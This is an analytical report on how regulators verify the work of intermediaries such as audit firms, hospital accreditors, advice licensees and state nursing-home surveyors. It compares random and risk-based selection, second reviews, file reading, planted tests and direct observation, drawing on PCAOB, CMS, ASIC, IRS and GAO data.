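In 2025 the PCAOB reviewed 64 audits at each of the Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers). At each firm it chose 48 by risk and 12 at random, and a "target team" that concentrates on current topics, such as work outsourced to offshore service centres, reviewed the other four. Its risk criteria include a heightened risk of material misstatement in the company's accounts. The PCAOB says it chooses some audits at random "to provide an element of unpredictability", which is meant to deter, and it does not use them to estimate a rate. It may not choose any at random at smaller firms, since its *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young Limited Corp* (2026) describes only risk-based selection for the three audits it reviewed.

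The most widely quoted result is the share of reviewed audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning that in the PCAOB's view the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. Thomson Reuters reported that the combined Big Four rate rose from 12 per cent in 2020 to 26 per cent in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20 per cent in 2024. In the 2025 inspections it was 8 per cent. Outside the Big Four, Thomson Reuters put the 2025 rate at 34 per cent for BDO and 33 per cent for Grant Thornton. BDO's rate had been 60 per cent a year earlier, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*.

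The 8 per cent deficiency rate applies only to the Big Four audits that the PCAOB inspected. It can't be extended to all Big Four audits, because the PCAOB states that its selection is not a representative sample and that its inspectors read only portions of each audit. A deficiency also does not necessarily mean that the company's accounts are wrong. The PCAOB warns that results may not be comparable across years or firms, because the mix of audits and audit areas keeps changing.

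CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds that chance explains the sharp fall in the combined rate in 2025 at 1 in 14,000. For Ernst & Young alone, whose rate fell from 28 to 5 per cent, the figure is 1 in 6,000, though picking the firm with the largest drop slightly overstates the evidence against chance. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, which leaves better auditing, changed inspection methods or a softer regulator. The author leans towards a softer regulator, because the SEC has replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget, and the board dated the four reports over nine weeks, after dating them all on one day the year before. The spread of dates could mean that firms persuaded the board to remove findings, but the process is confidential and the author admits that this is speculation.

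For each year, the PCAOB reports how many of the deficient audits came from risk-based selection. Assuming that this count excludes the target team's picks, the rest were chosen at random or by the target team. The following rates combine the four firms.

| Inspection year | Deficient among risk-based picks | Deficient among random and target-team picks |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 47 of 171 (27%) | 12 of 59 (20%) |
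| 2024 | about 24% | 5 of 63 (8%) |
| 2025 | 19 of 192 (10%) | 1 of 64 (2%) |

The rate also fell among the PCAOB's random picks. Choosing easier audits for the risk-based layer would have left that rate roughly unchanged, so it is unlikely to explain the whole decline. Other possible causes are real improvement in the audits, more lenient inspectors, inspectors choosing less demanding parts of each audit to read, and the board removing findings. The timing is some evidence that the new board did not cause all of the decline, because the random and target-team rate had already fallen from 20 to 8 per cent in the 2024 inspections, which the previous board reported. The numbers are small enough, though, that chance may have contributed to that fall.

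The table also gives weak evidence against gaming. If auditors worked carefully only where they expected inspectors, the randomly picked audits might well have looked worse than the risk-based ones, but they looked better in each year. The evidence is weak because the risk-based picks are harder audits.

The random picks reveal very little about a single firm. In 2025, the PCAOB reviewed 12 randomly chosen audits at each of Ernst & Young, KPMG and Deloitte, and none had a Part I.A deficiency. Even if it drew them with equal probability from all of a firm's audits, finding no deficiencies in 12 audits is compatible with a deficiency rate as high as 22 per cent.

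The series may not continue in its present form. Accounting Today reported that the new board plans to focus on firms' overall quality control systems instead of deficiencies in particular audits. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), an industry body, lists the same aim among the objectives in the board's draft strategic plan.

### What the SEC's inspector general found

A design that mixes random and risk-based selection depends on records of how the overseer chose files. The SEC's Disclosure Review Program checks the filings of more than 7,400 companies directly, but it also has to choose what to review. It must review each company at least once every three years, and its staff can add "elective" reviews based on risk.

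The SEC Office of Inspector General examined reviews from fiscal 2023 and 2024 and found that the programme had a risk-based process and met the three-year requirement. But only one of the programme's nine industry offices consistently recorded which risk factors had led to an elective review; the other eight did so occasionally or not at all. The programme's guidance had been in draft since May 2017 and covered only one of the six statutory factors, market value. Nobody had defined, for example, how volatile a share price had to be to count as "significant". Staff had documented what a review would cover in only about 40 per cent of the 43 annual-report reviews the inspector general assessed.

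In a survey, about 68 per cent of the employees who replied said they knew why they had chosen companies for extra review. They may well be right, and the programme's leaders pointed to the experience of the managers who make these choices. But this knowledge is lost when staff leave, and outsiders cannot use it. Without a record of the reasons, the SEC cannot test whether companies flagged for volatility had worse filings than companies flagged for size, and it cannot easily refute a charge of favouritism. It is also impossible to work out selection probabilities afterwards.

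The SEC's managers accepted the recommendations but denied that the findings pointed to any material problem with the programme's effectiveness (Ho, *SEC IG Urges Better Guidance, Documentation for Selecting Company Filings for Review*). The inspector general did not show that the SEC had chosen filings badly, but the SEC's poor records make it hard to show that its choices were sound. It could keep better records privately without revealing its criteria.

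### How random tax audits calibrate targeted ones

In 2022, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, had to defend how it selected taxpayers for audit after a media report suggested that some of its supposedly random audits were not random. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) examined the selections for tax years 2017 and 2019 in *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022). TIGTA found that the IRS had made the key decisions before each filing season began and before it selected any returns. The selection software worked as designed and contained no code that would force the choice of particular taxpayers.

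These random audits belong to the National Research Program, which runs alongside the IRS's ordinary, targeted audits. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes how the IRS uses the two together. The IRS divides taxpayers into strata by income and the credits they claim, and draws about 15,000 returns a year at random from these strata. Examiners check these returns almost line by line, and the IRS weights the results to estimate how much tax people underreport nationally.

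The IRS also uses the random audits to build the risk score that helps it choose targets for ordinary audits. It keeps the results of ordinary audits out of that score so that the score isn't based only on people the IRS already suspected. There is some evidence that this works. TIGTA (2009) found that audits became more productive when the IRS selected returns with formulas updated from random-audit data. The IRS has done less to maintain other scores. *Tax Enforcement*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some of the scores for choosing returns that claim refundable credits dated from 2001.

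Random selection does not help with what examiners overlook. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that IRS audits of randomly selected returns pointed to $145 billion a year in underreported individual income tax for 2014 to 2016. The IRS then adjusted statistically for noncompliance its examiners had missed, which raised the estimate to $278 billion. On those figures, even close examination caught only about half of the money, and the IRS had not investigated why.

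Random audits also take examiners away from more promising cases and burden taxpayers who have done nothing wrong. Henderson and colleagues, several of whom work at the IRS, tested whether one sample could both recover money and estimate total underpayment, using random audits from 2006 to 2014 as a stand-in for the whole population. When an algorithm always chose the returns with the highest predicted underpayment, it recovered a lot of money but gave badly biased estimates of the total. Choosing even a small share at random greatly reduced the bias but did not guarantee its removal. Their method groups returns by predicted risk, samples the riskier groups more heavily, and picks at random within each group. Because every return's probability of selection is known, weighting can remove the bias. The method recovered about as much money as the alternatives, but its estimates varied more from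 sample to sample.

The IRS is piloting AI models to choose returns for its research audits, and GAO criticised it for incomplete documentation of the models. Overseers of intermediaries work on a much smaller scale, so they could not calibrate a complicated score this way. From 2023 to 2025 the PCAOB selected 136 Big Four audits at random. If the true deficiency rate had held steady at 10 per cent, that sample would be enough to estimate the rate to within about five percentage points, and to tell whether audits chosen by risk are deficient far more often than those chosen at random.

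## What second reviews of the same cases have found

Whatever sampling method an overseer uses, it learns about an intermediary only from what a second reviewer finds in cases that someone has already checked. Medicare, Australia's financial regulator and the New York State Comptroller have all made this comparison, and each time the second reviewer found far more problems than the first. In fiscal 2019, for example, Medicare's state teams found serious deficiencies at 107 accredited facilities, and the accreditors had missed at least one serious deficiency at 93 of them. All three comparisons rest on the assumption that the second reviewer was correct, which an intermediary can reasonably dispute.

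### Medicare's reinspections

In Medicare's reinspections, the accreditor is the intermediary, CMS is the overseer, and a state team is the second reviewer. The state team surveys the facility again within 60 days, without knowing the accreditor's findings. For each condition-level deficiency the state team cited, CMS looked for a comparable one among the accreditor's findings.

Under the regulation, the test is whether the accreditor cited a comparable deficiency at condition level. CMS was more lenient and also gave credit if the accreditor had noticed the problem but rated it as less serious. But it scored surveys harshly, counting a whole survey as a miss if the accreditor missed a single deficiency.

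These counts produce the disparity rate, which CMS proposed to replace with separate outcome and process rates in the rulemaking it finished in June 2026. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* section for Medicare surveys gives a worked example. State teams reinspect 200 facilities and find 60 out of compliance. The accreditor had found comparable deficiencies at only 22 of the 60, so the disparity rate is

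(60 − 22) / 200 = 19 per cent

The accreditor in this example missed serious problems at 38 of the 60 facilities that had them, a miss rate of 63 per cent. The disparity rate estimates how likely an accredited facility is to have a serious problem that the accreditor overlooked, which a patient choosing a facility may want to know. An overseer judging the accreditor's skill needs the miss rate, because it measures how often the accreditor overlooks a serious problem when there is one.

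The gap between the disparity rate and the miss rate is just as wide in the real results. State teams carried out 363 hospital reinspections from fiscal 2017 to 2019, including 62 at psychiatric hospitals. In fiscal 2019 they reinspected 119 hospitals and found serious deficiencies at 60. Accreditors had missed at least one serious deficiency at 51 of those 60. The disparity rate was therefore 43 per cent (51 of 119), and the miss rate was 85 per cent (51 of 60).

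Both percentages count surveys and not individual deficiencies, of which accreditors missed 56 per cent at ordinary hospitals that year (72 of 129).

The next table gives both rates for every type of facility in fiscal 2019. The miss rates are calculated from CMS's counts.

| Type of facility | Reinspected | Serious deficiency found | Accreditor missed at least one | Disparity rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
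| Hospitals | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% | 88% |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 20 | 12 | 9 | 45% | 75% |
| Critical access hospitals | 13 | 7 | 6 | 46% | 86% |
| Ambulatory surgery centres | 67 | 26 | 23 | 34% | 88% |
| Hospices | 32 | 6 | 6 | 19% | 100% |
| Home health agencies | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% | 88% |
| All | 315 | 107 | 93 | 30% | 87% |

The disparity rate for accreditors of home health agencies was 8 per cent, about a fifth of the rate for accreditors of hospitals. The low rate is almost no evidence of the accreditors' skill, because there were few serious deficiencies to miss. State teams found them at only 8 of the 84 agencies, so an accreditor that noticed nothing would have scored 10 per cent. CMS explains the small number by noting that home health agencies treat people in their own homes and so have no building to fail on fire safety, the most common serious deficiency elsewhere.

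The miss rate can be too high because a hospital may repair what the accreditor found before the state team arrives. Suppose a hospital has ten serious deficiencies, the accreditor finds six, and the hospital fixes four of those within the 60 days. A state team that finds everything still wrong will cite six deficiencies, four of which the accreditor missed. The miss rate would be 67 per cent, although the accreditor missed 40 per cent of the original ten. Repairs do not inflate the disparity rate in this way, because its denominator is the number of facilities reinspected.

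CMS's latest report to Congress, dated August 2025, adds only five months of reinspections, from October 2019 until CMS suspended them on 4 March 2020. State teams visited 143 facilities and found serious deficiencies at 42. At 40 of those 42, accreditors had missed at least one serious deficiency. For ordinary hospitals, the disparity rate was 45 per cent, up from 42 per cent the year before. CMS says disparity rates have been unacceptably high for most types of facility since fiscal 2000. Its next report will cover 2022 to 2024.

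The 100 per cent disparity rate for psychiatric hospitals is the most alarming figure in the new results and the least reliable. State teams reinspected five of these hospitals, all accredited by the Joint Commission, and all five counted as misses. Yet the Joint Commission had reported some of the same problems at every one. For instance, state teams cited the patients' rights condition five times, and the Joint Commission had missed it three times. CMS reviewed the Joint Commission's psychiatric programme in fiscal 2022, partly by watching a survey, and found only minimal areas of concern.

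### What accreditors missed

Fire safety and the state of the building, which Medicare calls the "physical environment", accounted for the largest share of the serious deficiencies. In fiscal 2019, state teams cited ordinary hospitals for 53 such deficiencies, and accreditors had missed 24 of them. Accreditors missed a larger share of the deficiencies in infection control (11 of 17) and patients' rights (10 of 16).

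Relying on complaints would have directed CMS away from problems with the physical environment, the failure its reinspections found most often. State teams also visit accredited hospitals when someone alleges a serious problem, and they made far more of these visits than reinspections. Between fiscal 2019 and 2021, they cited 1,210 serious deficiencies on complaint visits to accredited general and long-term care hospitals. The most common categories were patients' rights, with 388, and nursing services, with 206. The physical environment was not among the top five. Patients are more likely to notice how staff treat them than a gap in a smoke barrier.

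### Advice files that Australian firms had already audited

For *Financial advice* (2017), the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) tested how well the licensed advice firms it regulates audit their own advisers' files. Here ASIC is the overseer, the firm is the intermediary, and the adviser is the subject. ASIC's analysts did the second review of 70 files, and an outside consultant did the other 90. A colleague then checked each review for consistency.

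ASIC chose 160 files in three stages. It started with 35 licensees belonging to five large financial institutions. From each institution, it took the largest licensee that mainly employed its advisers and the largest whose advisers were mainly self-employed. It then picked four advisers from each of these ten licensees: one who had raised compliance concerns at a previous institution, the one with the most customers, and two chosen at random from advisers with no bad history known to ASIC. Finally, it took four files per adviser, two from the licensee's latest routine audit and two from an extra audit that ASIC had ordered of the adviser's most recent work.

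The readers asked whether each file showed that the adviser had met the legal duties to act in the customer's best interests, give appropriate advice, and put the customer's interests ahead of the adviser's own. They then compared their answers with the licensee's audit. ASIC rated 29 audits effective because they had identified every breach it found, 91 partially effective because they had identified some, and 40 ineffective because they had identified none.

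ASIC's more detailed breakdown is less flattering to the licensees than those three categories.

| What the licensee's auditor had recorded | What ASIC found | Files |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | Compliant | 29 |
| Some breaches | More breaches | 19 |
| Comments on compliance issues, but no breach | Breaches | 72 |
| No breach or relevant comment | Breaches | 40 |

In most of the "partially effective" audits, the auditor had commented on a problem without calling it a breach. ASIC found a breach in 131 files. The licensee's auditor had identified a breach in only 19 of these and never caught everything. But the auditors noticed more problems than they reported as breaches, since they called for some corrective action in 80 of the 131 cases, compared with the 127 where ASIC thought it was needed.

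ASIC's headline figure, that 18 per cent of audits were effective, matches the share of files in the sample that ASIC considered compliant. This is because the auditors were right about all 29 of those files and not fully right about any of the others. If half the files had been compliant, the same auditors could have scored 50 per cent without doing their job any better.

The figure also can't be read as a rate for the industry. The 35 licensees employed or authorised about 40 per cent of Australia's advisers, but they were only 1 per cent of its advice licensees, and ASIC tested the largest of them. It deliberately included advisers with a bad history and drew files from audits with both high and low ratings, so it expected to find breaches. ASIC points out that 160 files are a very small part of the advice these licensees gave. The files also came from only 40 advisers, four from each,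 and an adviser's habits probably affect all four.

ASIC saw no difference in the rate or type of breach between advisers with past compliance concerns and advisers chosen at random, but the test was weak. It compared roughly 40 files with 80, so the margin of error on the difference is about 15 percentage points, or more if files from the same adviser resemble each other. Breaches were also found in 82 per cent of all the files, which left little room for a higher rate among advisers with past concerns.

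Auditors did somewhat better in the audits that ASIC ordered than in routine ones. Among files where ASIC found breaches, the auditors had missed every breach in 37 per cent of routine audits and 23 per cent of ordered ones. ASIC took this as a sign that lack of competence was not the only cause, and suggested that resources and training might matter too. Another possible reason is that auditors take more care when they know the regulator will read their work. But with about 65 files in each group, the 14-point gap could also be due to chance.

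### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these employers must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it, and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how well the department enforced it between July 2023 and June 2025.

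This arrangement fits the usual roles only loosely. The department did the first check, but it is a public enforcer, not a private intermediary. The Comptroller acted as overseer and second reviewer, although he had not delegated the work. The employers were the subjects. The bias auditors they hire are also intermediaries, but the Comptroller was testing the department's enforcement.

RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department found one problem among 32 companies. The Comptroller's team reviewed the same companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that the department had missed. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews and poor handling of complaints.

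The Comptroller called the 17 instances found among the 32 companies only "potential", and one company can account for several, so they do not show that 17 companies broke the law. An employer that has published no bias audit may be breaking the law or may not use an automated tool, and its website will look the same either way. Finding out requires asking the employer or inspecting its hiring software. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted, the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post their audits. Reviewers therefore have the least to read about the employers most likely to be in breach.

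### Whether the second reviewer is right

An accreditor or licensee that does poorly in such a comparison can object that the second reviewer was merely stricter, came later, or was wrong. The objection has some force because CMS counts what the state team found and the accreditor missed, but does not subtract what the accreditor found and the state team missed. With this method, two equally good teams would each look careless if judged against the other's findings.

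Suppose a state team and an accreditor's team survey the same hospital, which has three serious deficiencies, and each team independently has an 80 per cent chance of noticing each one. The state team has a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one deficiency that the accreditor's team missed, and the accreditor's team has the same chance of finding one that the state team missed. A high disparity rate therefore does not show that state surveyors are better than accreditors.

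A second review can still show that accreditors miss a lot. If the state team's findings are genuine, they are a sample of the deficiencies the accreditor could have found, even if the state team overlooked many others. At the 48 hospitals, accreditors had noticed 57 of the 129 deficiencies in that sample, or 44 per cent. State surveyors may be no better, in which case both teams miss more than half. The 44 per cent figure could be too low if the teams tend to notice different kinds of problem, or if hospitals had already repaired some of what the accreditor found. It could be too high if both teams tend to notice the same obvious problems.

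Timing is a serious difficulty for reinspection because CMS assumes that whatever the state team cites was already there when the accreditor visited. One way to test this assumption is to look at faults that change slowly. At ambulatory surgery centres in fiscal 2019 and 2020, state teams cited fire-safety faults in the building's construction 11 times, and accreditors had missed 10 of them. A building's construction seldom changes in two months. Infection control at a hospital can slip in a week, so timing may explain some of the infection-control deficiencies that accreditors missed, and they did miss a larger share of these than of building deficiencies. But they still missed 45 per cent of the building deficiencies at hospitals, and timing is unlikely to explain most of those.

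A file review largely avoids this problem. ASIC's readers judged the same advice as the licensees' auditors, and nothing the customer did later could change whether that advice had been appropriate. Some auditors had told advisers to amend the files, but such amendments would have left ASIC with fewer breaches to find.

Strictness is harder to rule out in ASIC's case. Its readers wanted positive evidence in the file that the adviser had met each duty, so an adviser who gave good advice but kept poor notes could fail. They found breaches of all three duties in 92 of the 160 files, yet ASIC classed none of the breaches as a serious compliance concern and drew no conclusion about whether customers had lost money. Whenever ASIC and an auditor disagreed about whether a file was compliant, it was ASIC that had failed the file. If both had applied the same standard and made random mistakes, auditors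 would probably have faulted a few files that ASIC passed, even among only 29. This suggests that they applied different standards.

The usual remedy is for both sets of reviewers to use the same criteria. The licensees' auditors and ASIC's readers were applying the same law, but most of the licensees' questionnaires had no direct question about whether the advice was appropriate, even though giving appropriate advice is one of the three duties. An auditor who followed such a questionnaire could pass a file that ASIC would fail. ASIC can fairly count that as a failure of the audit, because licensees must check compliance with the law, not with their own forms. But the remedy is a better questionnaire, and punishing the auditor for carelessness would not address the cause. Medicare has a milder version of the problem. Accreditors write their own standards, which must meet or exceed Medicare's,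 and give CMS a table that matches each Medicare condition to the equivalent standard.

Blinding addresses a different source of error, since a reviewer who knows that the first checker passed a case may defer to that verdict or look harder for a reason to overturn it. Medicare's state teams did not know the accreditor's findings, so neither could happen, although they presumably knew they were checking on an accreditor. ASIC's readers assessed each file before comparing it with the audit, but the licensees had supplied their audit results and working papers with the customer files. In New York, the Comptroller's staff were auditing the department, which gave them a reason to look for what it had missed.

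None of these measures shows that a particular finding is correct. To check that, an overseer can give the disputed cases to a third reviewer, who should not know which side reached which conclusion. The overseer should also mix in some undisputed cases so that the reviewer cannot assume every file contains a mistake. ASIC's peer check was a partial substitute, since it could catch a reader whose judgments differed from colleagues' but not an overly strict standard that they all shared. CMS judged whether the two surveys' findings were comparable and sided with the state team where they were not. For ASIC's sample, an adjudicator could have started with the 40 files in which the auditor had seen nothing wrong, a small job compared with the original review.

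Even without an adjudicator, we can calculate how often the second reviewer would have to be wrong to change the conclusion. At ordinary hospitals, the share of deficiencies that accreditors missed was 56 per cent. For that share to fall to 25 per cent, 53 of the 72 misses would have to be state teams' mistakes or problems that arose after the accreditor left. That many is hard to believe, given how many of the misses concerned buildings. The New York result is much more fragile, because the Comptroller's 17 findings were only potential violations, and asking the employers a few questions could rule out many of them.

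## Reading the file, repeating the work, or watching it done

The failures a second reviewer can find depend on her method. If she reads the file, she sees what the intermediary wrote down. If she returns to the hospital, she sees its present condition. If she accompanies the surveyor, she sees how he works while someone is watching. From June 2027, accompanying surveyors will be Medicare's only routine way of validating accreditors' work. Evidence from its own nursing-home programme suggests that Medicare will learn less as a result.

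### Failures that leave a trace

A skipped step usually leaves a gap in the file. If a surveyor had to visit four off-site clinics and the file has notes on only three, a reader can tell from the file alone. She can also spot an unsupported conclusion by comparing it with the evidence recorded there.

State agencies inspect nursing homes for CMS, so here they are the intermediary, although in hospital reinspections they are the second reviewer. State surveyors grade each deficiency, and the two most serious grades are "actual harm" and "immediate jeopardy", a risk of death or serious injury. For GAO's *Nursing Home Quality*, auditors reviewed 76 state surveys of homes with a history of poor care where the latest survey had found no actual harm. In 39 per cent of the surveys, the surveyors had documented problems, such as serious and avoidable pressure sores, that they should have graded as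 actual harm or worse. GAO picked homes with bad histories, though, so 39 per cent is not a rate for all state surveys.

Files are much weaker evidence about problems that nobody wrote down. From fiscal 2002 to 2007, federal teams resurveyed 976 nursing homes soon after the state's visit. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2008) reports that in about 15 per cent of these cases the state had failed to cite a serious deficiency. Including cases where the state had cited a serious deficiency but graded it too low raised the total to only about 16 per cent. Someone reading the state's reports might have caught the low grades, but would have found little or no evidence of most of the uncited deficiencies.

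Invented evidence is harder still to detect, because whoever invents it can record plausible results for tests nobody ran and make the file look complete. A reader may happen to notice the same measurements in two files, or one surveyor recorded in two towns on the same morning, but only if she compares files. Repeating the measurements can expose the invention, as it did in Gujarat, India, when second teams re-measured factory pollution that private auditors had reported.

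### The PIP breast implants

Sometimes the intermediary's file is honest, but the subject has deceived the intermediary. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, had approval to sell breast implants filled with a medical-grade silicone gel, but for years it filled many of them with a cheaper, unapproved industrial silicone. Under EU law, PIP chose and paid its own certifier, the German company TÜV Rheinland, which examined the design documents and audited PIP's quality system.

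The EU's Court of Justice described TÜV's checks in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), a case that began with a German patient's claim for damages. TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. PIP's founder later told French police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from TÜV. The fraud came to light in 2010, after French inspectors visited the factory.

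An overseer who reviewed TÜV's file in 2008 would probably have found design documents naming the approved gel and reports of visits where everything seemed to be in order. TÜV's conclusion followed from that evidence. The evidence against PIP was in papers TÜV had never collected. The patient argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone.

A careful reader could have noticed that the file contained no invoices and no tests of an implant, but could have called this a failure only if the rules required such checks. The court held that certifiers had no general duty to inspect devices, examine business records or make unannounced visits, although they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply.

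Repeating or watching TÜV's work would not necessarily have helped. A second certifier that gave the same notice and read the same documents would probably have passed PIP too, and PIP's staff would probably have misled an observer along with TÜV. Exposing the fraud required a different check, such as a surprise visit or a laboratory analysis of the gel. EU law now requires certifiers of higher-risk devices to audit manufacturers without notice at least once every five years and to test a sample of devices when they do.

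### Planted tests

An overseer who plants a test knows the right answer in advance, so there is no dispute over whether a second reviewer was too strict or came too late. In 2010, GAO tested Energy Star, the US government's label for energy-efficient products, by inventing companies and submitting 20 imaginary products for the label. The programme approved 15 of them, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. Government agencies did the checking in this case, but a private certifier that relies on applicants' paperwork could fail in the same way.

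With planted tests, the overseer also doesn't have to wait for real failures. Serious deficiencies are rare at hospices, so CMS would need hundreds of reinspections per accreditor to find enough of them for a comparison. An overseer that could plant faults would need only about 80 cases per accreditor.

An overseer cannot set up a dangerous hospital to test whether surveyors notice the danger. It could slip a faulty patient record among the real ones, but this would test only how well surveyors read records. The intermediary may also recognise the test. American clinical laboratories, for example, regularly receive samples whose correct results the test provider knows. They must treat these like patients' samples, but they know which samples are tests and may take more care with them. And a planted fault shows only whether the intermediary can recognise faults of that kind.

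### Medicare's move to direct observation

The case for watching accreditors at work goes back to at least 1999, when the HHS Office of Inspector General, the health department's internal watchdog, published *The External Review of Hospital Quality*. The report called Medicare's reinspections, known as look-back surveys, fundamentally limited. State teams judged hospitals against a few dozen Medicare conditions, while the Joint Commission used several hundred standards of its own. Hospitals also changed between the two visits. Each look-back took at least two surveyors two to five days. The surveys probably cost more than $2 million a year, or about $18,000 each based on the 113 done in 1997.

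Observers, by contrast, would see the hospital on the same day as the accreditor and could judge the surveyors' skill directly. Medicare tried this on 20 surveys in four states in 1996 and 1997. The HHS Office of Inspector General thought the approach promising, but was concerned that Medicare had published no evaluation of the trial and questioned whether silent observation was a good use of scarce, skilled surveyors. When the office's own staff joined one observed survey, they saw nobody give the accreditor's team any feedback.

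CMS tried again with the 30-survey pilot of 2018 and 2019, which covered 11 general hospitals, 10 ambulatory surgery centres, five home health agencies, three psychiatric hospitals and one hospice. The observers saw rigid timetables and unchecked assurances, which a look-back could not have shown directly because it compares only the two teams' findings. CMS also concluded that the yes-or-no checklists could lead a team to miss subtle but systemic problems. A second pilot began in October 2023, with a national contractor supplying the observers.

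In 2024 CMS proposed to keep look-backs and add observation, with a separate score for each. Most commenters on this part of the proposal wanted CMS to phase out or abandon look-backs. They objected to the burden on facilities, the shortage of government surveyors and the time between the two visits. In the final rule, CMS agreed that a look-back is not a one-to-one comparison and said that dropping it would spare facilities from having two full surveys within 60 days. It called direct observation the most effective way to measure accreditors' performance. In explaining this choice, it gave no figures on whether accreditors that did well under observation had also missed fewer of the problems found on reinspection.

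State teams will still return to accredited facilities to investigate serious complaints, and if an observed survey reveals a deficiency, CMS may order another survey of that facility before it takes enforcement action. Neither kind of visit produces a representative sample. CMS also dropped a proposal to collect all accreditors' survey reports, so it will not have a complete set of files to read instead.

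The same rule removes one of the watchdog's objections to look-backs. CMS will require accreditors to use the wording of the Medicare conditions in their own standards, so accreditors and state teams would judge hospitals against the same minimum requirements.

### What the process disparity rate counts

The rule replaces the old disparity rate with a "process disparity rate". For each observed survey, CMS counts the Medicare conditions that the accreditor's team should have examined (the expected findings) and those that observers saw it examine (the observed findings). The rate is

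(expected − observed) / expected

In CMS's example, observers see the team examine 75 of 100 expected items, so the rate is (100 − 75) / 100, or 25 per cent. An accreditor's overall rate is the average across its observed surveys in a programme.

Despite their similar names, the process disparity rate and the old rate measure different things. Suppose one team examines all 100 items but overlooks every serious problem in the hospital. Its process disparity rate is zero, the best possible score. Another team finds the hospital's only two serious deficiencies but runs out of time after 75 items, so it scores 25 per cent. Under the old measure, only the first team's survey would have counted as a miss.

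The process score is still useful. A team that never looks at infection control is unlikely to find a fault in it, so a high rate of such omissions gives CMS good reason to expect missed deficiencies. A low rate is much less informative, because a team can examine everything and still do it badly.

CMS could get an outcome measure from the same visits by counting the serious deficiencies that its observers noticed and the accreditor did not cite. The rule provides for disagreements over findings, giving CMS the final decision when the two sides cannot settle them. Because the observers are in the hospital at the same time as the accreditor, the count would avoid the time gap that weakens look-backs. It would probably be too low, though, because an observer who follows one surveyor sees mostly what that surveyor sees, and because the surveyor knows she is being watched.

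### Whether surveyors work differently when watched

During the pilots, CMS told accreditors which surveys it would observe. It had worried that they would send their strongest teams, but it says they did not and that observers seldom met the same surveyors twice. This is reasonable evidence that accreditors had no special team for observed surveys, but surveyors may still have worked differently with a government observer present.

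The new rule requires observers to arrive unannounced, which would prevent accreditors from choosing a team with the observation in mind. CMS warns that it may not always enforce this requirement, because it has not worked out how to coordinate the two teams' schedules. Even when observers do arrive unannounced, the surveyors will know they are being watched from that point on.

GAO has worried about this in nursing homes since the 1990s. Its *Nursing Homes* (1999) criticised Medicare for relying too much on observation, in the same year that the health department's watchdog recommended more observation of hospital surveys. About 90 per cent of federal inspections of nursing homes were observed surveys. In the previous year, federal teams had independently resurveyed only one or two homes per state, out of more than 17,000 nationwide. Two-thirds of those resurveys found more serious deficiencies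 than the state had found a month or two earlier. GAO's testimony to Congress, *Nursing Homes*, added that federal regional offices varied in how much time they spent observing.

By 2008, GAO had six years of results from both methods, covering 976 resurveys and 4,023 observed surveys. It warned that surveyors may be more attentive than usual when observed, so observation "may not provide an accurate picture" of their typical work. It also credited observation with letting federal staff give quick feedback and identify training needs. Observers rated 7.7 per cent of state teams below satisfactory at investigating and 9.2 per cent at deciding what counted as a deficiency. Weaknesses in these skills could help explain why states missed deficiencies, which a resurvey alone cannot do.

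The two methods agreed to some extent. In nine states, at least a quarter of federal resurveys turned up serious deficiencies that state inspectors had missed. Six of those nine states also rated below the national average on both skills when their inspectors were observed. Only 16 states nationwide rated below average on both, so if the methods were unrelated, only about three of the nine would be expected to.

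Wyoming and South Dakota were exceptions. Each had missed serious deficiencies in four of 12 resurveys, but observers never rated their teams below satisfactory on either skill. One state's ratings are weak evidence. Wyoming had only 18 observed surveys, and a state with average teams would get no poor ratings for deciding deficiencies in that many surveys about one time in six. But the federal office in Denver, which covered both states, gave only one poor rating for deciding deficiencies in 140 observed surveys across its region, compared with about 13 expected at the national rate. Chance does not explain that difference. Either the region's teams performed unusually well when watched or Denver's observers were lenient. GAO recommended that CMS compare the two sets of results regularly, and the health department agreed.

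The nursing-home programme also addresses CMS's complaint about timing. CMS shortened the gap between the two surveys to between 10 and 30 working days and told federal teams to include at least half of the residents whose care the state had examined. Federal surveyors must also say, for each deficiency the state did not cite, whether the state should have cited it on the evidence available at the time of its survey. In one case they found that a home had failed to carry out monthly drug reviews since June 2006, before the state's visit, so the problem could not have developed between the two surveys.

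Regional offices did not always follow these instructions. In 2007 the average gap was 15 working days in the Boston region and 39 in the New York region, and from 2003 to 2007 about a fifth of resurveys included too few of the same residents. Timing also continued to affect the comparisons. GAO examined 71 deficiencies that federal teams had graded as serious and states had graded lower. The state's grade was too low in 27 cases and appropriate at the time in 22, and the records were insufficient to judge the other 22. An overseer that counted every difference as a state's mistake would have been wrong in at least three cases in ten.

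The resurveys also do not give a national failure rate, because federal offices did not choose a representative sample. In fiscal 2007, 15.3 per cent of resurveys found a missed serious deficiency. The share was 16.5 per cent when deficiencies graded too low were included, and GAO reports that this broader figure fell to 14.1 per cent in 2008. GAO considers the longer trend unclear because the narrower figure had moved between 11.1 and 17.5 per cent since 2002.

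### Which method answers which question

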